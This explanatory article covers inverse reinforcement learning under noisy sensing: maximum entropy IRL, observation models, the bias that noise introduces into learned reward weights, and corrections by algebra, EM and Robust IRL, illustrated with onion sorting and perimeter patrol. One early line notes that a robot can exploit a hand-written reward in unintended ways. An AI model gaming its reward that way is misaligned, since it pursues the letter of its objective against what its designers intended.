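# Learning reward functions from demonstrations when the learner's sensors are noisy

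## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what does it assume the learner can see?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person or machine is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. That person or machine is the *demonstrator* (many papers say "expert"), and the system that studies the record is the *learner*. The learner looks for a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation and action a higher number the more the demonstrator wants it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, with computational models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Roboticists took it up because people can often show a machine how to do a task that they would struggle to specify.

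Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot can exploit a hand-written reward in ways its designer never wanted. A learner could instead copy the demonstrator's actions without using a reward. But Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a slight change in the environment can make a copied rule for choosing actions useless, even though the preferences behind it still hold.

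The reward function that the learner infers depends on what its sensors record. Suppose a robot watches a person sort onions and throw the blemished ones in a bin, but its camera misses a blemish. The robot then records the person throwing away a good onion. If it treats this record as accurate, it has some evidence that the person wants good onions thrown away.

### The forward problem and the inverse one

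Most IRL methods model the demonstrator's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

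A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It either assigns one action to each state or gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0), (s_1, a_1), \ldots$ Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has a set of the demonstrator's trajectories and the MDP without $R$, and must find the reward that best explains the trajectories.

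Many different rewards make the demonstrator's behavior optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to every state and action, doesn't change the best policy. A small set of trajectories also provides no direct information about states the demonstrator never entered. An IRL method therefore needs some principle for choosing among the candidate rewards.

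### Reward features and maximum entropy

The usual first step is to restrict what a reward can look like. A designer picks $K$ *reward features* $\phi_k(s, a)$, often simple yes-or-no properties, and the learner assumes that the reward is their weighted sum:

$$R_\theta(s, a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \, \phi_k(s, a)$$

In onion sorting one feature equals 1 when a blemished onion goes into the bin, and another equals 1 when a good onion goes back on the table. The learner then has only the weights $\theta_k$ to find. (Neural networks can replace the hand-made features, at a price that comes up later.)

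Along a trajectory, feature $k$ adds up to a discounted total $f_k(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \phi_k(s_t, a_t)$. The average of that total over a policy's trajectories is the policy's *feature expectation*. Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected value of a policy is the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by its weight. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore has the same expected value as the demonstrator's policy, whatever the true weights are. This is useful because the learner can count features but cannot see the weights.

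Matching the counts still leaves many possible distributions over trajectories. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the learner should take the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that commits it to the least beyond the counts themselves. Written out, *maximum entropy IRL* solves

$$\max_{P} \; -\sum_{\tau} P(\tau) \log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1, \qquad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_k(\tau) = \hat{\phi}_k \;\text{ for every } k,$$

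where $\hat{\phi}_k$ is the average of $f_k$ over the recorded trajectories.

Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, go through the solution step by step. They attach a multiplier $\theta_k$ to each feature constraint and a multiplier $\eta$ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative with respect to $P(\tau)$ to zero:

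$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \sum_k \theta_k f_k(\tau) + \eta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\tau) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(\tau)\right)}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $Z(\theta)$ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights, and the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. (This form suits actions with fixed outcomes. Where outcomes are random, the transition probabilities have to come in as well.)

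Putting the solution back leaves a function of the weights alone, $\log Z(\theta) - \sum_k \theta_k \hat{\phi}_k$, which the learner minimises. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_k(\tau) - \hat{\phi}_k,$$

the expected feature count minus the observed one. If the demonstrator puts blemished onions in the bin more often than the current weights predict, the gradient is negative and the learner raises that weight. It then solves the MDP again with the new reward, recomputes the expected counts and repeats until the two sides agree. Summing over every possible trajectory is hopeless in all but tiny problems, so Ziebart and colleagues computed how often the policy would visit each state instead.

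Suppose a demonstrator chooses repeatedly between option A, whose single feature has value 1, and option B, where that feature is 0, and picks A three times in four. To match this rate, the learner needs a feature weight $\theta$ that satisfies $e^\theta / (e^\theta + 1) = 0.75$, which gives $\theta = \log 3$, or about 1.1. This weight means that the demonstrator likes the feature, though not enough to choose it every time.

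### The assumption that the record is right

The demonstrations enter this calculation only through $\hat{\phi}_k$, which the learner computes from the states and actions in its record. The standard method assumes that these are the *ground truth*, the states and actions that actually occurred. This assumption is often explicit; Arora and Doshi, for example, stipulate in their formal definition of the problem that the learner has observed every trajectory perfectly.

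If the sensor in the toy case records a third of the A choices as B, the observed frequency of A falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The fitted weight then falls to zero, and the learner concludes that the demonstrator has no preference between A and B. The optimisation works correctly, but the frequency it uses is wrong. Correcting that frequency is also difficult. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert, Gui and Doshi, 2022) shows that when the learner only partially observes the demonstration, its estimate of the "observed" feature expectations unavoidably depends on the model it is trying to learn.

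To reason about such errors the learner needs a description of its own sensor. An *observation model* gives the probability of each possible observation for each true state and action. Arora (2023), in *Framework and Algorithms for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Imperfect Observations*, a doctoral dissertation, writes it as

$$P\left(\langle s, a\rangle_o \mid \langle s, a\rangle_g\right),$$

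the chance of recording the pair $\langle s, a\rangle_o$ when the demonstrator really produced the pair $\langle s, a\rangle_g$. For a perfect sensor this is 1 when the two pairs agree and 0 otherwise. For a whole trajectory, Arora multiplies the probabilities of the individual steps. That treats each misreading as independent of the others once the truth is fixed, which looks optimistic for an onion whose blemish faces away from the camera for several frames in a row.

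The observation can be something other than a state-action pair, such as a microphone reading, as long as the model gives the probability of that observation for each true state and action. The learner still has to work backward from the observation to infer the true state and action.

### Four different things called noise

Papers on imperfect demonstrations use "noise" for several conditions that have little in common. Here it refers to *perception noise*, meaning errors in the learner's record that come from its own sensors or recognition software. For example, a person discards a blemished onion, but the robot records the onion as good. The demonstrator did nothing wrong, so a more skilled one would not fix the problem.

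*Occlusion* means that part of the demonstration is missing, as when a patrolling robot turns a corner and the learner loses sight of it. In one respect this is a milder problem than noise, because the learner knows where the gaps are but can't tell which frames it has misread. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, handle both conditions, using a separate technique for each. For occlusion, they assume that the learner can identify the missing stretches, and they average over what might have happened there.

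The demonstrator can also make mistakes. Someone who knows that an onion is good may still drop it in the bin through carelessness or a slip of the hand. The record of that action is accurate even though the behaviour is imperfect. IRL methods have long allowed for such mistakes. Bayesian IRL, for example, commonly gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A larger $\beta$ makes the choices more random. Maximum entropy IRL also allows for mistakes, because its exponential distribution gives poor trajectories some probability.

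Last, the demonstrator may also have *imperfect senses*. A sorter who rolls a hand over a whole batch of onions judges them less reliably than one who lifts each to eye level, and may bin a good onion, mistakenly believing it is bad. Because that action makes sense given what the sorter perceived, the learner would have to model what the sorter believes as well as what the sorter wants. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, treat differences between what the demonstrator and the learner can observe as a separate topic. Shahryari and Doshi assume that the demonstrator always knows its own state and action, and that only the learner is uncertain.

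These distinctions are easy to lose. When the record shows a good onion in the bin, the cause could equally be a camera error, a careless sorter or a mistaken one, and each needs a different fix. Arora complains that much of the work on faulty demonstrations doesn't make clear whether the demonstrator or the learner's perception is at fault.

### Onion sorting and perimeter patrol

Two tasks recur in the research on noisy sensing, largely because Prashant Doshi's group at the University of Georgia has done so much of it.

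In *onion sorting*, a Sawyer robot arm watches a person at a table pick up onions, inspect them, bin the blemished ones and put the rest back. The long-term aim is to automate vegetable-processing lines. For his experiments on perception noise, Arora describes the task with 22 states, each combining the onion's location, the hand's location and a judgement of the onion's quality (blemished, unblemished or unknown). The five actions are attending to a new onion, picking it up, inspecting it, binning it and returning it to the table. Eleven hand-made features make up the reward. A neural network called SA-Net turns the camera's images into state-action pairs, but it can miss a blemish. It can also mistake an onion held just above the table for one held up for inspection, because the two regions are close together.

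Even this small task has up to 110 state-action pairs, so a full observation model would need 12,100 probabilities, which would be laborious to measure by hand.

In *perimeter patrol*, a robot moves back and forth along hallways, and the learner has to reach a goal without entering the patroller's view, which extends up to three grid cells ahead. The learner infers the patroller's reward to predict where the patroller will be, and times its own run accordingly. A state is the patroller's grid position and orientation, and the actions are to move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. One version, which Kenneth Bogert and Doshi used before Arora did, reproduces part of a floor of a university building. It has 124 states and six reward features: one for changing grid cell, and one for turning around in each of five regions. Weights of 0.57 on moving, 0.43 on turning in a particular region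 and zero on the rest are enough to keep the patroller cycling.

The sensor varies between experiments. In some, the learner watches from a spot where it can't see most of the route. In Shahryari and Doshi's version, it hides and mainly listens. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance, so a single reading gives some information about where the patroller is but not which way it is going. To work out the direction, the learner has to track how the intensity changes, while background noise corrupts the signal throughout.

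### Scoring what the learner has learned

Many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, so comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number would be misleading. Researchers therefore tend to compare policies. Arora defines *learned behaviour accuracy* as the share of all states in which the learned policy chooses the same action as the demonstrator's. Arora and Doshi had earlier defined it over only the demonstrated state-action pairs, which is an easier test because it leaves out states the learner never saw the demonstrator handle.

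The measure counts every state equally, although a single wrong action at the bin may ruin the sorting while ten wrong actions elsewhere do no harm. It also penalises a learner for choosing a different action that is just as good. Computing it requires the demonstrator's true policy, which is usually available only in simulation. Some experiments add the *inverse learning error*, which is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's. This error does not penalise equally good actions, but computing it requires the true reward as well as the demonstrator's policy, so it too is mainly useful in simulations.

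When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a simulated robot's joints, two actions almost never match exactly. For these tasks, Arora replaces the yes-or-no match with a closeness score, which is one minus the ratio of the distance between the two actions to the largest possible distance. An action that is wrong by half the available range scores 50 per cent, so scores on these tasks are not comparable with scores on the onion task.

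## How does noisy sensing distort the reward that is learned?

Most inverse reinforcement learning fits its weights to counted features, so a sensor that changes the counts also changes the reward. The effect is easiest to see with a single yes-or-no feature. Suppose the feature is present in a fraction $p$ of the demonstrator's choices, and the sensor reports the wrong value with probability $e$, whatever the truth. A recorded "yes" is either a real yes that the sensor read correctly or a real no that it misread. With enough data, the recorded frequency therefore tends to

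$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$, so noise shrinks each frequency's distance from 50 per cent by a factor of $1-2e$. At $e = 0.5$, every recorded frequency is 50 per cent regardless of the true preference, and above that the recorded preferences are reversed.

More demonstrations make the learner more certain of the recorded frequency but do not correct its bias, because the formula does not depend on the number of demonstrations. If $p$ is 0.9 and $e$ is 0.3, the recorded frequency settles at 66 per cent, which is 24 percentage points too low. A hundred demonstrations will usually put it within about nine points of 66 per cent, and ten thousand within about one.

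Sensor noise can badly distort the recorded frequency of rare events. If a careful sorter drops a good onion in the bin only 2 times in 100, and the sensor misreports this feature 10 per cent of the time, the recorded rate will be 11.6 times in 100, and about five in six of the recorded slips will never have happened.

### How weak a strong preference can look

In the earlier choice between two options, where only the better one has the feature, the maximum entropy weight is $\theta = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, where $p$ is the proportion of choices that go to the better option. A demonstrator who picks the better option 90 per cent of the time has a weight of $\ln 9$, or 2.20. If the sensor flips 30 per cent of the readings, the better option makes up only 66 per cent of the recorded choices. The fitted weight is then $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, or 0.66, which is less than a third of the demonstrator's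 true weight.

| Sensor error rate | Recorded share of the better option | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Even a 5 per cent error rate reduces the fitted weight by about a sixth. Sensor errors also limit how strong any preference can appear. If 30 per cent of readings are flipped, a demonstrator who never picks the worse option still appears to pick it 30 per cent of the time, so the fitted weight cannot exceed $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85.

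A weakened preference causes mistakes when the learner has to weigh it against other preferences in a new situation. If the learner faces the same two options and always takes the one with the higher reward, it will behave perfectly, because 0.66 is still positive. But suppose the better option now takes some effort, and that effort has a weight of −1, which the learner has measured correctly. The demonstrator would make the effort, since 2.20 outweighs 1, but the learner would not, since 0.66 is less than 1.

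### Noise in continuous measurements

The same problem arises when the sensor reports positions or forces that are slightly off. Much of the work on this case comes from *inverse optimal control*, the control engineers' close relative of IRL. It assumes that the demonstrator minimised a weighted sum of known cost features within known limits. At a minimum, small changes to the demonstrator's control inputs $U^*$ bring no improvement, which gives a set of equations of the form $J(U^*)\beta = 0$. Here $J$ holds the gradients of the features and limits, and $\beta$ holds the unknown cost weights along with a multiplier for each limit. (These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions.)

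With noisy records $U_d$ the equations usually have no exact solution, so the standard method looks for the $\beta$ that makes the squared left-hand side as small as possible. In the simplest case, noise adds a random term $N_d$ with mean zero to the gradients. Averaged over many demonstrations, the quantity to minimise tends to

$$\|J(U^*)\beta\|^2 + \beta^\top \mathbb{E}[N^\top N]\,\beta.$$

The first term is the one the learner wants. The second penalizes weight on features with noisy gradients, and its size does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem, meaning a regression with noise in the explanatory variables. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, point out that the plain least-squares estimate is biased and does not converge to the true weights as the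 number of demonstrations goes to infinity.

### What sequences add

A learner often has to infer actions from states, for example by comparing a hand's position in one frame with its position in the next. If the sensor misreads each state 10 per cent of the time, independently, both readings are right only 81 per cent of the time, so nearly one in five inferred actions rests on at least one wrong state. Each misread frame affects two actions, the one leading into it and the one leading out.

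Position errors in continuous tracking also distort the speeds a learner computes. If a tracker's position readings have a random error of about 1 cm, and the learner computes speed from frames a tenth of a second apart, the speed is off by about 14 cm per second, so a patroller standing still appears to move. A faster camera makes this worse if the errors in successive frames are independent, because the learner divides the same position error by a shorter time.

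Misreadings can also produce an impossible trajectory. Suppose the learner places a patrolling robot one cell to the side of its true position, on the far side of a wall, so that the robot appears to pass through the wall and back. Under the true dynamics that trajectory has probability zero whatever the reward is, so a method that scores rewards by the probability of the whole trajectory can't use it. Discarding such trajectories biases the data toward places where the sensor works well. A method that only counts features may not detect the error. It will count a visit to the far cell and raise the weight on whatever features are there. If no possible behaviour could produce the recorded counts, no finite weights will match them, and the weights can grow without limit during fitting.

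*Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) deals with this problem for several agents who each pursue their own objective. Fitting the optimality equations directly to noisy or incomplete observations does not give a meaningful answer. The study could use that approach as a baseline only after estimating the most likely trajectory that obeyed the dynamics.

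When a task's reward depends on the order of events, a sensing error can change the structure of the inferred task as well as its weights. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari et al., 2026) studies *reward machines*, which represent such a reward as a small state machine. In one task, the agent is rewarded only if it visits the coffee machine and then the office. If the detector misses the coffee machine, the trace shows a reward just for visiting the office. The agent in this study learns from its own experience, not from a demonstrator, but a record of someone else's behaviour could mislead a learner in the same way.

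### Errors that reverse a preference

The sensors discussed so far mostly err at the same rate $e$ in both directions. Such errors weaken the learned preferences but don't change their order as long as $e$ is below one half. Real errors, however, tend to cluster in one direction, as when the onion robot's camera repeatedly misses blemishes.

Suppose a perfect sorter handles a poor batch of 100 onions, binning the 80 that are blemished and returning the 20 good ones to the table. The camera never mistakes a good onion for a blemished one, but it misses 3 blemishes in 10. It therefore records 56 blemished onions and 24 apparently good ones going into the bin, and 20 good ones going back to the table. The sorter seems to have discarded 24 of the 44 onions that looked good. A learner fitting only those 44 choices would conclude that the sorter slightly prefers to discard good onions.

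With the same camera and a batch in which only 20 onions are blemished, 6 of the 86 onions that look good to the camera go into the bin, and the learned preference still has the right sign. The harm a sensor does therefore depends on both its error rate and how often the demonstrator meets the situations that the sensor gets wrong.

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2022), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, compared sorting by the expert with sorting by learners trained on noisy observations of a human. The expert binned seven onions, all of them blemished. A maximum likelihood IRL method with no model of the sensor binned ten, of which three were good. Some of that gap may come from the learning method and not the camera, but good onions in the bin are what the arithmetic would lead one to expect. (AIRL, a neural method that comes up later, did worse still.)

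### Slack, penalties and the noisily rational demonstrator

IRL already has several ways of tolerating imperfect data, but they may not handle sensor noise.

One is *slack*, which lets the learner's expected feature counts differ from the recorded ones by up to a set tolerance. This is sensible when the sample is small and the recorded count could be off in either direction, but in the two-option example it makes the error worse. With a tolerance of 5 points, the learner may choose any frequency from 61 to 71 per cent, and maximum entropy selects 61, the closest to an even split. This lowers the weight further, from 0.66 to 0.45. A tolerance wide enough to include the true figure of 90 per cent also includes 50 per cent, which makes the weight zero.

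*Regularization*, a penalty on large weights, also shrinks the learned weights. It helps when scattered misreadings have given small weights to features that the demonstrator ignores, but it can't restore a preference that sensor noise has weakened.

Bayesian IRL models the demonstrator as noisily rational, with a randomness parameter $\beta$. Adjusting $\beta$ can correct for the sensor's errors on one choice, but no single value works for both weak and strong preferences, because flipped readings compress strong preferences more. If $\beta$ were 3.3, a demonstrator with a true weight of 2.20 would choose the better option 66 per cent of the time. A learner that happened to assume this value would recover the right weight, although it would attribute the camera's errors to the demonstrator. For a second choice, which the demonstrator gets right 99 per cent of the time, the same sensor records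 the better option 69.6 per cent of the time, and recovering the true weight of 4.60 takes a $\beta$ of about 5.5.

Even when the randomness comes from the demonstrator, the learner has to assume the right amount of it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows that a demonstrator who is more or less random than the learner assumes looks exactly like one with a rescaled reward. The paper's bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, and no number of demonstrations removes the bias.

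The model also cannot explain impossible transitions, such as a patroller walking through a wall, although it allows for an occasional wrong turn. And it treats mistakes as less likely the more reward they lose, whereas a camera misses a blemish because of the lighting or the angle, regardless of how much the sorter values the onion.

Errors in a consistent direction seem to be especially harmful. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) tests behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward, on a task called FetchPick. When the demonstrations had unbiased Gaussian noise, the success rate was 44 per cent; when the noise also had a constant offset, it was 9 per cent. With uniform noise, adding an offset reduced it from 75 per cent to zero. Reward learning may respond differently, but neither averaging nor a model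 of random mistakes can correct for an offset.

### Experiments that vary only the noise

To isolate the effect of sensing, an experiment should keep the demonstrated behaviour fixed and change only the noise in the record. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025) did this in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* for three simulated systems: a mass on a spring, an inverted pendulum and a simple model of a steered vehicle. For each system, they added random noise, scaled to the average input, to the inputs of an optimal control sequence. They gave the learner 10 noisy copies and repeated every experiment 10 times. The table gives the standard least-squares method's average error in the recovered cost weights, whose true values lie between 3 and 10.

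| System | 0.01% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.00 | 4.34 | 4.12 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.01 | 8.60 | 8.60 |
| Steered vehicle | 0.00 | 372.84 | 434.81 |

The errors jump at 5 per cent noise and then barely change for the first two systems, a pattern that a gradual weakening of preferences would not produce. Most of the error seems to come from the limits on the inputs. When a demonstrator pushes as hard as a limit allows, a noisy reading falls slightly above or below the limit and almost never exactly on it. The standard method then treats the limit as irrelevant and attributes the demonstrator's restraint to a preference.

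Treating readings above the limit as if they were on it cut the spring error to 0.39 at 5 per cent noise. It left the pendulum error at 8.50 because it does not correct readings that fall below the limit. A method that used the size of the noise to soften the boundary reduced the vehicle error to 0.25, but doubling the noise raised that error to 0.64.

The results in the 2023 paper were less regular. As the noise rose from 5 to 10 to 20 per cent, the standard method's error on a spring system fell from 2.38 to 1.41, then rose to 2.89. On a model of blood glucose control, it rose from 0.12 to 0.13 to 0.24. Rickenbach and colleagues intended the noise to represent either poor measurement or an unskilled demonstrator, since the two look identical in this set-up.

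*Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023) covers the range of noise more finely, with 40 random observation sequences at each of 22 noise levels, for two players trying to avoid a collision. The standard method recovered the players' objectives reliably from noiseless observations, even incomplete ones. Its performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the observations included only part of the state.

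More data becomes useful again once the learner corrects for a known noise distribution. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) tests such a method in 400 trials on a simulated heating system. With 512 trajectories, the average error in the cost weights, scaled to unit length, fell to about 0.02 at all three noise levels.

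*Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) simulates an observer trying to infer what a radar is optimising from the channels and power levels it uses. When the observer had 1,000 trajectories, the value lost by following the learned policy rose only slightly, even with up to 30 per cent of the actions misread.

The design probably explains much of this. The radar has about 150 valid actions, since it can use 15 runs of adjacent channels, each at 10 power levels. If the misreadings spread evenly over the 149 wrong actions, each wrong action appears in about 0.2 per cent of readings and the right one in 70 per cent, a ratio of roughly 350 to 1. In the two-option example, the same error rate leaves a ratio of at most 7 to 3. The study also measured the value of the resulting behaviour rather than the accuracy of the learned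 reward, and the behaviour can stay good as long as the best action still ranks first. The learner has no such margin when a camera above a sorting table keeps confusing the same two regions.

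## How is the noise corrected when the sensor's error rates are known?

A learner that knows how often its sensor errs can sometimes undo the damage with algebra. In the two-option example the recorded frequency is $q = p(1-2e) + e$, so

$$p = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

With 66 per cent recorded and 30 per cent of readings flipped, this gives $0.36/0.4$, or 90 per cent, which is the demonstrator's true rate. The fitted weight returns to 2.20.

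The correction increases sampling error. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any chance error in $q$ by 2.5, and the learner needs about 16 times as many demonstrations to estimate $p$ as precisely as it could with a perfect sensor. With only 100 choices, the recorded frequency will reach 70 per cent or more in roughly one sample in five. The formula then estimates the true frequency at 100 per cent or more, which no finite weight can produce.

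The formula also covers only one isolated choice. In a trajectory, each state constrains the next, and an observation such as a sound level isn't a flipped version of the true state or action. Most methods therefore treat the true trajectory as a *hidden variable*. The learner considers the trajectories the demonstrator could have taken, weights each by how well it fits the observations and how plausible it is for this demonstrator, and takes the weighted average of their feature counts.

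### Breaking the circle with EM

A trajectory's plausibility depends on the demonstrator's reward, which the learner is trying to infer. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) deals with this by alternating between two steps. In the E-step, the learner uses its current reward estimate to infer the hidden trajectory. In the M-step, it refits the reward to the inferred trajectory.

Suppose the learner begins by guessing that the demonstrator picks the better option half the time. When the sensor reports the better option, the probability that the demonstrator really picked it is

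$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7,$$

and when the sensor reports the worse option, the probability is 0.3. The better option makes up 66 per cent of the reports, so the new estimate is $0.66 \times 0.7 + 0.34 \times 0.3$, or 56.4 per cent. The learner refits the weight to this figure and repeats the calculation with 56.4 in place of 50. The second pass gives 61.7 per cent, the tenth 80.7 and the twentieth 86.5. It takes about 37 passes to come within one point of the true 90 per cent.

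Progress is slow because such a poor sensor gives little information about any single choice, so the current guess dominates each estimate. Starting from an even split, the first pass closes a fraction $(1-2e)^2$ of the gap. This fraction is 16 per cent here, and would be 64 per cent with a sensor that erred one time in ten. The starting guess doesn't affect the final answer unless it is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, in which case no reading can change it.

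The same reasoning repairs the onion example, in which the camera missed 3 blemishes in 10 and the sorter seemed to prefer discarding good onions. The camera recorded 56 blemished onions going into the bin and none going back to the table. If it catches only 7 blemishes in 10, those 56 imply 80 blemished onions, all of them binned. The 24 that it missed account for every good-looking onion in the bin, so the sorter never discarded a good one. (This relies on the figure of 3 in 10 being right; the effect of a wrong figure comes up later.)

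### Pedestrians with an unreliable tracker

Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, brought hidden states into maximum entropy IRL. They wanted to predict where people on video would walk, using software that tracked each pedestrian imperfectly. Their *hidden-variable Markov decision process* (hMDP) is an MDP in which the pedestrian knows his or her own position $s_t$, but the learner has only a noisy reading $u_t$ of it. The probability of a path and its readings together is

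$$P(s, u) \propto \exp \sum_t \left[ \theta \cdot f(s_t) + \log P(u_t \mid s_t) \right],$$

where $f$ holds features such as grass, pavement and the distance to a car. A path therefore scores well if it crosses ground that pedestrians like and also stays close to the tracker's readings. The observation model $P(u_t \mid s_t)$ is a Gaussian bell curve around the true position. Its logarithm acts as one more feature, with a natural weight of 1, and training can lower that weight if the tracker is imprecise.

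The study tested this on 92 videos from two scenes, with two trackers. An in-house tracker kept only high-confidence detections and left many gaps. The other, a leading tracker of the time, left no gaps but tended to drift away from the pedestrian. With the model, the in-house tracker's average distance from the true path fell from 52.1 pixels to 1.4, and the other's fell from 19.9 to 5.3. A model of what pedestrians want therefore seems better at filling gaps than at overriding plausible but wrong readings.

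Kitani and colleagues fixed the start and destination of each walk in this test, which makes filling gaps much easier. They measured the accuracy of the paths, not of the reward, and their training procedure used feature counts averaged over demonstrated trajectories. The result is good evidence that preferences help clean up a noisy track, but weaker evidence that a learner can recover those preferences from the noisy track alone.

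Osa and colleagues describe a different way to reduce noise, which is to assume that the demonstrator acts similarly in similar states. Readings from one state then help correct those from another.

### Filling in what the learner could not see

The EM procedure that later methods use for noise came from work on occlusion. *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (Bogert, Lin and colleagues, 2016) starts from a flaw in the simplest remedy, which is to skip the missing parts of a demonstration. If a feature occurs only where the learner can't see, skipping those parts leaves the feature's gradient at zero, and the learner never finds its weight.

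An expectation-maximization (EM) method splits each trajectory into a visible part $Y$ and a hidden part $Z$. The E-step computes $P(Z \mid Y)$ under the current reward and uses it to average the feature counts over the possible values of $Z$. The M-step then fits the reward to those averages.

Their main example shows how much a learner can infer about something no sensor recorded. People sorted 24 balls into two bins while a motion-capture system and video camera recorded them. Some balls were soft clay, which a hard grip would deform, but the equipment did not measure grip force. Because gentle grabs generally took longer, the model's state included the duration of the previous action. From these recordings, a robot arm learned how to sort the balls and which kind needed a gentle grip.

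EM can settle on a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Bogert and colleagues ran it from several starting weights and kept the run with the highest entropy. Bogert and Doshi's *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* addresses cases where several robots block one another from view. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the approach to demonstrations that arrive a few at a time, and proves that performance keeps improving as demonstrations accumulate. All this work on occlusion assumes that the visible parts of the record are correct.

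### Robust IRL, step by step

Shahryari and Doshi's method, *Robust IRL*, combines the hMDP with EM and drops the assumption that the visible record is correct. It also lets each observation depend on the action. Shahryari (2016) notes in a master's thesis, *Inverse reinforcement learning under noisy observation (Robust-IRL)*, that earlier work treated only the state as hidden.

Including the action takes some care when the observation is a sound. Comparing successive loudness readings to find the patroller's direction would make each observation depend on two time steps, which the model doesn't allow. Shahryari and Doshi get around this by treating the whole sound curve within one step as a single observation. If the patroller moves at constant velocity, its squared distance from the microphone is a quadratic function of time, so the loudness follows

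$$I(t) = \frac{k}{at^2 + bt + c}.$$

The learner fits this curve to whatever samples it has and uses the fitted parameters as the observation. A rising curve suggests that the patroller is approaching. The fit also covers moments when the microphone took no sample.

**Bayes' rule for the trajectory.** Write $\omega = (o_1, \ldots, o_N)$ for the observations, $\tau$ for a possible true trajectory and $O(o \mid s, a)$ for the observation model. The method assumes that $O$ is available. Then

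$$P(\tau \mid \omega) \propto \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{N} O(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{fit to the sensor}} \times \underbrace{P(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=1}^{N-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{plausibility of the behaviour}}.$$

The policy $\pi$ follows from the current reward weights, so every change to the reward also changes how the learner interprets the observations.

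**Corrected feature expectations.** Ordinary maximum entropy IRL counts each feature in the recorded trajectory. Robust IRL replaces that count with an average over the possible trajectories. For $M$ observation sequences,

$$\hat{\phi}_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \omega_m) \, f_k(\tau).$$

If the sensor is perfect, only one trajectory has any probability and the formula reduces to the ordinary count.

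The learner now looks for the joint distribution $P(\omega, \tau)$ with the greatest entropy whose expected feature counts match $\hat{\phi}_k$. In the ordinary problem, $\hat{\phi}_k$ is a fixed number and the problem is convex, so any local optimum is the best solution. Here $\hat{\phi}_k$ contains $P(\tau \mid \omega)$, which depends on the distribution the learner is choosing. This makes the problem non-convex, and setting the derivative to zero leaves an extra term with no closed-form solution.

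**The log-linear approximation.** Shahryari and Doshi drop the extra term, as Bogert and colleagues had done, following earlier work on maximum entropy with hidden variables. This leaves

$$P(\omega, \tau) \approx \frac{\exp\left(\sum_k \theta_k f_k(\tau)\right)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

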